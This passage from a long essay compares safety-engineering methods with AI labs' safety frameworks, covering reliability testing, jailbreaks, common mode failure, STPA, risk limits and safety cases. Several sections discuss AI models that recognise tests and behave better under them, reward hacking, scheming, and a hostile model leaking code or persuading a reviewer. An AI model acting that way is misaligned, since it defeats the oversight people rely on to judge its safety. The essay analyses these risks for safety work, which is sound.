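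Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. By 2011 computers were fast enough to simulate very long tests, and they thought the main doubt had moved to the test set-up and to whatever decides if a result counts as a failure. An AI lab can also run 30 million automated tests, but if it uses another model to grade them, its confidence depends on how many dangerous answers the grader misses.

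### If a model can tell that it is being tested

The arithmetic above works only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, a condition Littlewood and Strigini also set. Nobody can use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

With ordinary software, meeting the condition is mostly a matter of carefully finding out what users do and imitating it. A language model may notice signs that a request is artificial, such as unnatural wording or a company that doesn't exist, and behave better than it would with a real customer. Suppose it recognises 99 out of every 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 100 of the 10,000 tests give any evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100, or 300,000 dangerous answers a day. If the model recognises every test, no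 number of tests will help. The lab couldn't tell these situations apart, because the results would look equally clean.

Shlegeris's point about adversaries is strongest here. Littlewood and Strigini described a shortage of evidence, which anyone with enough money can reduce by testing more. More testing does not help when a model behaves differently under test, because the results no longer support the safety claim.

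Safety engineers have noticed this but haven't said much about it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) mentions in passing that a model might learn to "game" its evaluation. It also discusses o1, an OpenAI model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. OpenAI's staff caught the model reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers didn't intend) by reading that reasoning. McDermid and colleagues count this as evidence that written reasoning can help evaluators, but they add that it isn't clear how accurately the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

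Assuming that every model is a perfect deceiver would also be a mistake. In another post in his thread, Shlegeris writes that in his research he often assumes a model that constantly tries to defeat its safeguards, is very good at planning how to do so, and knows exactly what the safeguards are. He does this to be cautious, and he doesn't think that cases that meet all three assumptions account for most of the risk from misaligned AI. If a model only sometimes notices that it is being tested, testers still get some evidence, though it is weaker.

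### Attackers who can try again

Malicious users cause a different problem for the arithmetic. McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, compared the failure rates that engineers accept with the results labs were then publishing. Engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, were succeeding in tens of per cent of attempts.

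Even a 10% success rate understates the danger, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. When one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it, so the success rate rises although the model hasn't changed. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a valve in a chemical plant, but the rate at which attacks on a model succeed depends partly on who is attacking it and what they have recently learned.

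McDermid and colleagues argue that whether the labs' figures are really so far from acceptable depends on the context of use. A jailbreak that gets a tutoring program to swear does little harm, while one that gets a model to explain how to spread a disease could do a great deal. This helps a lab identify where a jailbreak's success rate matters, but not how to estimate it.

The engineers' main tool for arguing about attackers is the security assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case but makes claims about a system's security. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, describe the method as gaining significant traction after the success of assurance cases for safety, but they still call it "emerging" in their subtitle. Shlegeris was therefore fair to call this work experimental four years later. The method's traction does show that engineers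 had recognized the problem of adversaries and begun working on it before most labs had any safety framework, though it isn't evidence that the method keeps attackers out.

### When the guard and the model share a weakness

McDermid and colleagues tried to bring the two fields together. They call the labs' work "upstream" safety because it concerns a model's general abilities, and traditional engineering "downstream" safety because it concerns a particular product in its setting. A humanoid robot, for instance, needs different safeguards in a care home than in a factory.

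Safety engineers have also worked on learned systems for some time. McDermid and colleagues point to York's guidance on assuring machine learning and to a new standard for AI in road vehicles. They also describe a change in car safety that makes a common caricature of their field less accurate. Engineers there used to look for failures and assume that a car which worked as intended was safe. Now they also assess whether the intended function is safe, partly because automated cars drive in surroundings that designers don't fully understand. But the learned systems in these examples mostly do one task, such as spotting pedestrians, and experience with them doesn't prepare engineers for a model that will attempt almost anything a user asks.

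The critics' most useful idea for the labs is common mode failure, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a lab has one model check another's answers, and each misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both learned from the same data and have the same blind spot, they could miss the same one in 100, and the second model would add nothing.

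Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that even programs written by separate teams do not fail independently. Experiments had found that having several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An attacker makes this worse by searching for those inputs.

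AI safety researchers had proposed that a trusted AI adviser might eventually vouch for another model. McDermid and colleagues say this argument would be especially prone to common mode failure unless the adviser were a different model with different training data. Some AI safety researchers have reached a similar view. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert opinions, quotes one person who worried that a copy of Claude might come across an argument that turned it against people and then pass it on to all the other copies. This expert thought developers would need a variety of models whose faults were unlikely to coincide. Safety engineers already had a name for this problem, common mode failure, but the expert said it came to mind only through considering how to write a comprehensive safety case.

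The York paper also gives some support to the charge of ignorance. In a footnote on why labs guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the researchers assume that the worry is that a thief could use them to infer the model's structure and rebuild it. But the weights are most of what a thief wants. Anyone who has them and the software to run them can use the model without the lab's safeguards, and the structure is often the less secret part. (The main text is better, and says that theft would let others replicate the model and possibly exploit its full capability.)

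They also compare using an AI adviser to the halting problem, and call the proposal highly questionable for that reason. The halting theorem says that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But programmers routinely show that a particular program stops. So the theorem is no obstacle to an adviser judging one particular model, though the danger of common mode failure is.

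McDermid and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own field. They ask how established safety engineering can cope with general-purpose models that are "beyond the ability of established analysis methods to assess". Engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand, and McDermid and colleagues say this can't keep up with the scale and speed of AI. They say engineers will need software to help, possibly including general-purpose AI. This is close to what Shlegeris said, although they conclude that the two fields should work together.

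### Analysing a model that might be hostile

In 2025 Shlegeris and a colleague wrote a safety case with the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*. The safety case covers "AI control", meaning safeguards that are supposed to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. His co-author compared the work to turning "crayon drawings of safety cases into blueprints".

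Later that year, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried out STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands, on the same scenario. An AI company has a model that writes code and runs experiments for its researchers. The company doesn't know whether the model is trustworthy and wants to stop it from sending secret code to outsiders. Mylius drew a diagram of the people, teams and programs involved, showing who could give commands to whom. He then checked each command for the four ways it could be unsafe.

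One danger Mylius found is that staff might discover the model trying to send code out but delay shutting it down because an important project is under way. This danger has little to do with the model's inner workings. Mylius then looked for possible causes. The security staff may lack the authority to overrule research managers, the managers may underestimate the harm a leak would do, and everyone may believe that closer monitoring will be enough.

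He found technical and human causes too. A bug could stop a safety command from taking effect, and if the company had no way to check, nobody would know. A model could also persuade a human reviewer to approve something harmful. An analyst who looked only at the software or only at the staff could miss this, because it requires both a model that can reach the reviewer and a reviewer who is open to persuasion.

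These findings weaken one half of Shlegeris's argument. An AI system looks like a simple arrangement around one opaque part only if the analyst leaves out the company that runs it. Mylius listed 14 elements for his scenario, including the engineers who maintain the safeguards, the reviewer and the internet. These are much easier to understand than the model, and engineers have studied for decades how organisations like this go wrong.

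STPA is also better suited to analyzing adversaries than the older methods are. The *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard as a condition that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings, and an adversary can be thought of as someone who creates those surroundings. The analyst doesn't need a failure rate for the model and can assume that it will try to misbehave, then ask what would stop it. Shlegeris's description of safety engineering fits FMEA, where each part has known ways of failing, much better than it fits STPA.

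Mylius has shown that STPA can be applied to a possibly hostile model and will turn up plausible problems, but not that it finds more than the labs would. He says that the original safety case was never meant to be exhaustive, and he doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes. He studied a scenario on paper and followed up four unsafe orders that he chose as illustrations. He didn't compare his list with what a group of experienced lab staff would have produced in an afternoon's discussion, which is close to how companies currently look for risks. Their frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

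His best evidence of practical value comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA on an ordinary computing service, not a learned system. They found defects and estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The team made this estimate in hindsight, and the people who reported it included John Thomas, the handbook's co-author.

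STPA does not make the model any less opaque. An analyst can only list the misbehaviour that someone thinks of, and a very capable model might do something nobody thought of. Mylius recommends the method as a supplement to capability tests and a check on existing safety cases. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that labs are likely to release models without such cases. Mylius accepts that this may happen but says the list of dangers would still be useful to the labs.

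### Which criticisms does this answer?

Shlegeris's argument most weakens any demand for a failure rate for the model itself. Khlaaf's frequency grades make sense for a program that misses cancers on darker skin, because patients aren't trying to fool it. They make much less sense for a request from a terrorist or for a model that is hiding its goals. Regrading a hazard after each change, as she recommends, has the same weakness. If a model can recognise the test, the developers' changes may stop the bad behaviour in tests but not in the product.

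Khlaaf's operational design domain also needs some changes. A car company can tell drivers not to use automated steering in a storm, and most have good reason to listen, but a person who wants to misuse a chatbot won't be put off by a statement that it is only for homework. A lab can still enforce some limits without users' cooperation, for example by giving the homework version no access to the internet. The question of where a model may be used then becomes a question of what it can reach, which researchers on AI control also ask.

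The argument doesn't affect the criticism that a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. If anything, adversaries strengthen that criticism, since an attacker can target the people and software around a model as well as the model itself. The argument also doesn't affect the complaints that labs have no systematic way of looking for hazards and that words like "red teaming" suggest more testing than has taken place. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to labs setting their own limits on risk would be no stronger or weaker if AI models were as easy to understand as a barrier motor.

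Some alignment researchers have independently come to share safety engineers' doubts about their own methods. In the same collection of expert views, Greenblatt says that writing safety cases would probably be bad for researchers' thinking, because they would be arguing for why a model is safe. Leveson raised the same objection in 2011 about aircraft and other systems that did not involve machine learning. Feakins and colleagues at York call the methods of safety assurance "technology-agnostic", which is more plausible for the structure of an argument than for the statistics used in it.

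The difficulty of measuring a model's failure rate is a problem for the labs too. If an engineer can't show that fewer than one use in a million ends in disaster, a lab's own staff can't either, because they have the same opaque model and the same tests. A lab can fairly reply that nobody knows how to produce the number its critics want, but it then has to explain what it relies on instead when it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

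## Why did the labs not adopt numerical risk limits?

Siméon Campos thought a lab that cannot say how likely its models are to cause a disaster should not build stronger ones. He argued this in October 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a long post published under the name simeon_c. Anthropic had issued the first responsible scaling policy five weeks earlier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR, was encouraging other companies to write their own, and Campos expected the labs to push governments to base regulation on these policies.

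Campos was not a career safety engineer. He told readers that he had spent four to six months studying the safety standards of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months on committees that write AI standards, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars. He had spent a few dozen hours on the scaling policies. He is therefore a better guide to what the standards require than to how reactor engineers estimate probabilities, and his argument depends on both.

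### The policies beside ISO 31000

Campos defined risk management as showing that risks are below an acceptable level. This requires choosing that level first, and "we don't know" counts as a failure. He wrote that engineers can argue that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they understand how reactors work and fail. Nobody could make such an argument for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

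He compared the elements that ARC wanted in a scaling policy with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guide to risk management for organisations of any kind.

| What ARC wanted in a policy | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organisation will take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequences | Any statement of likelihood, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
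| Protections and evaluations: which safeguards the lab needs, and how it will notice danger early | Risk analysis and evaluation: sources, likelihoods, consequences and controls, compared with the criteria | An estimate of the level of risk, and a systematic search for risks, including those from several capabilities together |
| Response: whether the lab will pause if its protections fall short | Risk treatment: options that include not starting the activity, removing the source, or knowingly accepting the risk | A level that the safeguards have to bring the risk down to |
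| Accountability: how outsiders can tell that the lab keeps its word | Monitoring, review and reporting | Not much, though Anthropic planned to tell the people exposed to the risk only after release |

Campos says that most people who work on standards in the EU consider ISO 31000 weak, and that risk managers from industries such as medical devices consider it extremely weak. It lets each organisation choose its own risk limit, so a lab could comply while accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe, as long as it wrote that figure down.

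Campos ranked the lack of numbers first among the faults he listed. Anthropic wrote in its policy that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to be able to survive outside the company's control. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If a lab calls something unlikely and it happens anyway, nobody can tell whether the lab managed the risk badly or had bad luck. He raised the same objection to a warning sign that ARC proposed for biological weapons, a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree do as well as specialists with PhDs. He asked why the threshold was "most", and whether it would be fine if only one graduate in ten could now make a weapon.

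He also complained that the labs had no procedure for making sure their list of dangers was complete, a gap Mylius later tried to fill with STPA. He pointed out that nuclear accidents tend to surprise people, and that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident was possible.

Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". ARC's proposal allowed a company to continue with a dangerous model if it believed that stopping would leave AI development to worse companies, as long as it justified this to its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos replied that every lab believes it is one of the good ones. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to include only a weaker version, but he didn't think a company should decide on its own to increase catastrophic risk for everyone else. Two years later, Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about who sets the limits.

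Campos wanted to keep the labs' capability tests as a way of monitoring risk, rename the labs' policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and have each one state that it was not a model for legislation. He also proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a particular government would steal an ASL-3 model.

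### One in 10,000 and one in 100

As an example of a stated limit, Campos cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million years.

Elsewhere in the post he reported that some forecasters and AI safety researchers had told him the yearly chance of an ASL-3 system causing human extinction was above 1%, with estimates as high as 5%. He suggested calling a 1% risk of catastrophe "catastrophic scaling".

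The 1% and 1 in 10,000 figures measure different things, so their ratio of 100 doesn't show that the labs were running at least 100 times the risk that regulators allow a reactor. Correcting for the differences would raise the ratio in some cases and lower it in others.

Core damage means that the reactor's fuel has overheated and begun to fail. It is ruinous for the owner but need not kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. In the level crossing example, core damage is closer to the car stuck on the rails than to the collision. Extinction is the worst possible collision, so the ratio of 100 understates the gap.

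The reactor limit also applies to each reactor separately. If a country had 100 reactors, roughly as many as the United States has, and each was exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in a given year would be 1 − (0.9999)^100, or about 1%. Campos doesn't say whether his experts had in mind one ASL-3 model or all of them. If they meant all of them, their figure should be compared with the one for all 100 reactors, and the two percentages are the same.

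Campos got his figures by asking people he knew, whereas reactor engineers calculate the chance of core damage by combining the chances that pumps, valves and operators fail, many of which they can take from records. He doesn't say how many people he asked or how he worded the question, and he describes the 1% as a chance of extinction in one place and of "catastrophic risks" in another. The 5% is also conditional on labs measuring capabilities as badly as they do now, so it includes the chance that a lab mistakes a more dangerous model for an ASL-3 one.

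A fairer comparison uses the danger to a single person. If there is a 1% chance each year that an AI system kills everybody, then each person has a 1% chance each year of dying that way. Chauncey Starr's upper limit for nuclear power was about one death a year for every 10,000 people, so the AI risk would be about 100 times higher. Even if Campos's acquaintances overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the actual risk would only just meet Starr's upper limit, and Starr wanted designers to aim far lower. This comparison also leaves out the people who would never be born if everybody died.

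So his conclusion holds despite the poor comparison if the guesses were within a factor of 100 of the truth. Nobody can show whether they were. Campos considers this a reason to stop, because the lab is responsible for ruling out the danger.

### Replies from the policies' defenders

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, replied the same night in a comment under Campos's post. He found the post frustrating because he agreed with most of it. He wrote that the existing policies were insufficient, but he thought nobody disputed that. The important question for him was whether writing such policies into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later. He thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new chances to act.

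In a separate defence of the policies, Hubinger had written that he hoped labs would promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and that governments would then make the promises compulsory. By the time models were capable of taking over, researchers would understand their inner workings well enough to tell whether they were hiding their goals, and if not, scaling would stop. He wanted the policies to say openly that nobody yet knew what evidence would show that such a model was safe. He also thought companies would more readily give up profits they might make in the future than profits they were already making, which was a reason to get the promises early.

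Campos replied that he had never seen a framework in a specialised field change fundamentally within five years without accidents. He cited the EU's cookie banners, which everyone dislikes and nobody had fixed, and nuclear and aviation safety, which improved over decades and largely after disasters. He thought policymakers rarely return to a rule that looks good enough. He also complained that whenever he criticised the existing policies, their defenders pointed to better versions that did not exist yet, which made the idea impossible to criticise.

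Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, who had worked on aligning language models at OpenAI and was by then an alignment researcher outside the labs, defended the policies on similar points, though not in reply to Campos. He guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, could cut the risk about tenfold, because signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe did. He accepted that this might still leave a great deal of risk, and thought it was reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible". He didn't regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and said he would have had serious reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder.

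Christiano praised Anthropic for choosing a test threshold that he thought had a "well over 90%" probability of triggering before any irreversible catastrophe. A reactor engineer would want a more precise figure. But Christiano was comparing the policies with what labs would otherwise do, whereas Campos was comparing them with what would be acceptable, so both could be right.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had called the policies a good compromise with people who disagreed with him. Campos pointed out that many people who were more worried than Karnofsky had objected strongly. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress. He also defended starting with a rough version, writing that industry-wide standards often take years to revise but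 companies usually change their own policies faster. Anthropic did revise its policy quickly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, was the ninth in less than three years.

Another commenter also opposed the demand for numbers, but because they wanted development to stop immediately. They agreed that nobody understood the models, and argued that experts could at best work out a minimum level of risk from the ways they already knew a system might fail. They warned that if advocates asked for a long risk assessment instead of a halt, governments would assume that someone could measure the risk properly, and that a wrong number would do more damage than a vague phrase.

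Campos accepted much of this. He expected the first estimates to be too optimistic, especially those from machine learning researchers, as he believed early estimates of reactor risk had been in the 1970s. But he thought good forecasters would account for their ignorance in their estimates, so a high figure would reflect how little anyone knew. They could also practise by predicting smaller incidents and learning from their mistakes. This would help with frequent events such as jailbreaks, but predicting jailbreaks well doesn't show skill at predicting an event that has never happened. As a check, Campos also wanted labs to use methods that don't rely on probabilities, such as working through particular accident scenarios.

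Campos reckoned that a solid first version of what he wanted would take only five people working full time for six months. But he thought labs would refuse because an honest risk assessment would probably tell them to stop, so he considered it "pretty doomed" to ask them kindly. He wanted ARC to find some source of bargaining power, such as legislation or bad publicity. He was inferring the labs' motives and offered no evidence from inside one.

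### Fitting the tests under a limit

In 2025 Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Its subtitle describes it as bridging the gap between current AI practices and established risk management, so Campos still saw a gap sixteen months and several new lab policies later. The framework keeps the capability tests but subordinates them to a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company must not exceed.

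Two kinds of measurement connect the tests to the risk tolerance. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once a company has set its risk tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of safeguards to keep the risk below the tolerance.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company will accept at most a 0.5% chance each year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. It believes that 50 people a year would seriously try, and that a model with a certain test score would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, it should expect an average of half an extra attack a year, so the safeguards have to stop 99% of these people from getting help. If the next model raises each person's chance by five points, the safeguards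 have to stop 99.8%.

The framework makes the lab's reasoning visible, which the labs' own thresholds mostly don't. An outsider can ask why a safeguard that stops 95% of attackers isn't good enough, and get an answer. It also shows which inputs are weakest, though it can't make those guesses any better. Nobody knows whether 50 people would try or 500, and with 500 the first model would already need safeguards that stop 999 out of 1,000.

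Campos and colleagues anticipated the objection that this work would delay releases. They argue that a company can set its risk tolerance, model the risks and choose its thresholds before it finishes training a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later based its assessment of the companies' frameworks on their scheme. Its criteria call for each company to state its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, and to explain why meeting the control threshold would keep the remaining risk below that tolerance.

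### Right, but out of reach

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that the standard should be high, but doubted that anybody would meet it. In January 2025 he considered the strictest form of the demand for low risk, a high-assurance safety case, which has enough evidence to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. He wanted such a case to show that a company had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He put the chance that a leading company would manage this at under 20%, assuming that within four years a company built AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

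He guessed that 0.25% was the level of risk at which going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable, if nobody were racing. He weighed the danger against the harm of waiting, since people would keep dying of causes that better technology might prevent. He also had some sympathy for 1%. Spread over ten years, 0.25% is about 1 in 4,000 a year, so the limit he considered unreachable is looser than the American limit for reactor core damage, although the outcome it covers is far worse.

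Greenblatt's argument begins with the theft of model weights. A company would have to protect them even from operations that the most capable governments treat as top priorities. He thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

The next risk was scheming. He considered it reasonably likely to begin with and doubted that the available tests could rule it out. He gave about a 15% chance to an unusually lucky case in which the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all looked reassuring. Even then, he would still think there was about a 3% chance that the model was scheming. By his count, the company would need further evidence that cut the risk by a factor of about 13 to get from 3% to 0.25%.

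The safeguards that AI control researchers design for hostile models might provide some of this reduction. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control could not reduce risk tenfold without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it could not reduce risk fourfold under the same condition. A tenfold reduction would lower a 3% risk to 0.3%, which is still slightly too high, and a fourfold reduction would lower it to 0.75%.

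A company could hope that earlier AI systems would speed up its safety research. Greenblatt optimistically assumed one year with systems that made researchers three times as productive and another with systems that made them ten times as productive, then halved the benefit to account for delays and other difficulties. This gives about six extra years of work. But five of those years depend on the more powerful systems, which might be scheming and could sabotage the research, so the company would need a safety case for those systems as well.

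A researcher who starts out thinking that scheming is very unlikely will find most of these steps easier. Greenblatt answered that even colleagues two to four times more optimistic than he was would not expect to rule it out with confidence. He also saw that a numerical limit raises the question of whose estimate counts, because experts start from such different assumptions. He proposed relying on safety researchers whom labs and governments respect, such as Christiano.

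Greenblatt didn't expect a company to pause if it couldn't make its case, because the pause might last for years and would leave it behind the leaders. He also said he would usually not want a company to pause if it was notably more responsible than its rivals, because it could use its powerful systems to reduce the danger from everyone else's. He guessed that companies would probably carry on even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, and that some would stop if they believed that risk was above 50%.

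This is the white knight clause again, this time recommended by a safety researcher outside the labs. Greenblatt admitted that the leaders of less responsible companies would reason the same way. Campos's objection applies only to Greenblatt's recommendation, but Greenblatt also predicted that no lab would stop. That prediction is more likely to be right if every lab thinks it is the careful one. A limit set by one company could then do little, so an effective limit would have to come from governments or from an agreement among the companies. Greenblatt thought both unlikely if powerful AI arrived soon.

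### What writing a safety case does to the writer

Greenblatt also objected to safety cases as documents because he feared, as Leveson did, that they bias the people who write them. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he added that companies would make the bias worse, because they would probably go ahead whether or not the case was any good, and would want it to make them look as good as possible.

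He proposed a risk report instead. It would gather the evidence about the danger of catastrophe at a company now and in the near future, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and cases where nobody has enough evidence to rule a danger out. The report wouldn't have to include an estimate of the risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it, check whatever the company blacked out before publication, and say whether the omissions mattered. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the whole report.

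Greenblatt gave the main counterargument himself. The evidence about powerful AI will probably be thin, and the companies will control most of it. People will conclude that a company should pause if it has to argue that its model is safe and fails, but that it can carry on if outsiders have to find evidence of danger and fail. He agreed that the burden of proof should lie with the companies, but he expected them to write poor safety cases and didn't think that pointing this out would cause enough alarm to make them stop. He was willing to have a company put its attempt at a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

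Feakins and colleagues at York responded to the charge of bias, noting that engineers had argued about this for years. They said the fault Greenblatt described was that of alignment safety cases, which researchers write when a model is finished to justify its release. A proper safety case, they said, collects evidence about risk from the start of development, including evidence that leads the designers to change the design. If a team has to choose what to leave out of the training data because of its risk assessment, the assessment does more than defend a decision already made.

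The York researchers explained what the method is for. That is a good answer to the claim that safety cases must be one-sided, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's prediction about what a lab under commercial pressure would do with the method. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that had used the method for years, and the people who wrote it still started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

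The York researchers are less persuasive on how to set the limit. They point out that if a model has any chance of ending humanity, the severity appears to be infinite, so no estimate of the risk could be low enough. They think the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" helps with this. But if the harm is infinite, so is the gain from reducing the risk slightly, and no cost can be grossly out of proportion to that gain. The principle only works if someone first puts a finite value on the harm, which everyone has avoided doing.

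The York researchers also concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may struggle with frontier AI. In one of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the York researchers suggest that a developer could accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Labs do have numbers like these, but they measure how a model behaves in tests. A company would still need to know how often the same behaviour appears in real use, and how often it leads to harm, before it could compare the result with a limit.

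### "Risk assessments" for an American audience

Joshua Clymer, lead author of one of the first papers to propose safety cases for advanced AI, said more about politics than about probability. He gave his views by email for the collection of expert opinions on whether the AI safety community should prioritise safety cases. The collection's author received answers from only Clymer and one anonymous expert, and took the other opinions from published work.

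Clymer advised people in the United States to stop using the term "safety case" and say something like "risk assessments" instead. He associated safety cases with the nuclear industry, where people write hundreds of pages and officials review them very slowly, and with European regulation, which had a bad reputation in American politics. He also thought that risk reports were better for the near future, because they take less work and a company doesn't have to get through them before it can continue.

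Campos would have counted that last advantage as a defect, because a company that only has to describe its risks can describe a large one and carry on anyway. The anonymous expert instead thought that, since developers want to release systems that might be dangerous, somebody should require them to argue that the systems are safe enough.

Clymer believed that companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them was more work than it was worth. He thought a couple of years of careful research could make developers more than 90%, and perhaps more than 95%, confident that AI far beyond human ability was safe. He said this would be less assurance than the situation called for. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance of being wrong, 20 times Greenblatt's limit.

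Buck Shlegeris gave reasons why outsiders may have overestimated how much delay the labs would accept. He wrote that staff at an AI company have an incentive not to describe this accurately, because doing so would make their employer sound reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies, meanwhile, didn't like to discuss modest precautions in case they lowered expectations. As a result, he thought, researchers spent too much time on high-assurance methods that no company was likely to adopt.

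### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic's first policy listed the safeguards that the company thought would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, but it didn't attach a probability to "acceptable". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company did commit to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level.

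Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It introduced a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, recommendations for the whole industry, and risk reports with rules about their contents, redactions and external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he took significant responsibility for the change and said he had been pushing for it for about a year. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, which had always included a warning that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause whatever others did, and said the company was responsible for that.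 He also felt that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

Campos warned in 2023 that an exception for competition would undo the commitments. Anthropic's policy had included such an exception from the start, and the company did later drop its promise to pause, though it did so by publicly rewriting the policy, not by quietly invoking the exception. Hubinger had hoped that early promises would be easier to obtain. They were, but Anthropic gave this one up before any government had made it compulsory.

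The new reports resemble what Greenblatt had proposed, including in their attention to redactions and outside reviewers. The resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from Greenblatt, and Karnofsky gives his own reasons for the change. Anthropic says that in April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. A safety engineer would count this as a step towards assurance, because it opens the company's claims to outside scrutiny. But there is still no agreed limit that a reviewer could cite to show that the risk is too high.

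OpenAI's vocabulary moved closer to the risk managers'. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2023, Campos had recommended that labs start from a risk management profile based on NIST's framework. On paper, OpenAI came close to what he recommended, though nothing suggests that his post was the reason.

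OpenAI still did not set numerical risk limits. It calls its thresholds for hacking ability "measurable", but it measures the model's capability rather than the risk. In biology, for example, it compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control, but OpenAI doesn't specify how small the chance of evasion would have to be. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and is still working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Its training pauses in 2026 followed incidents, not a calculated probability that had passed a limit.

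A lab can follow ISO 31000, ISO 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's code of practice without ever giving the probability of a disaster at which it would stop. The first three call for an organisation to decide how much risk it will accept but don't set the amount, and the EU's code makes risk estimates optional.

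## How did safety cases enter lab policy, and what changed on the way?

The labs avoided numerical risk limits but took up the safety case. By 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to safety cases in their frameworks, and two international reports on AI safety had adopted the idea. The people who brought it into AI policy were mostly alignment and governance researchers, and they changed it along the way. In March 2026 three researchers at the University of York objected that the AI version kept too little of the original method.

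### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Much of the later work builds on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, a March 2024 paper by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues. Researchers and lawmakers had been asking developers for evidence that their models were safe, but had said little about what that evidence should look like. A California bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination", which the four authors thought was vague. None of the four listed an affiliation in safety engineering. Joshua Clymer listed no employer, and his co-authors were at Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy. They thanked Siméon Campos and Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for comments.

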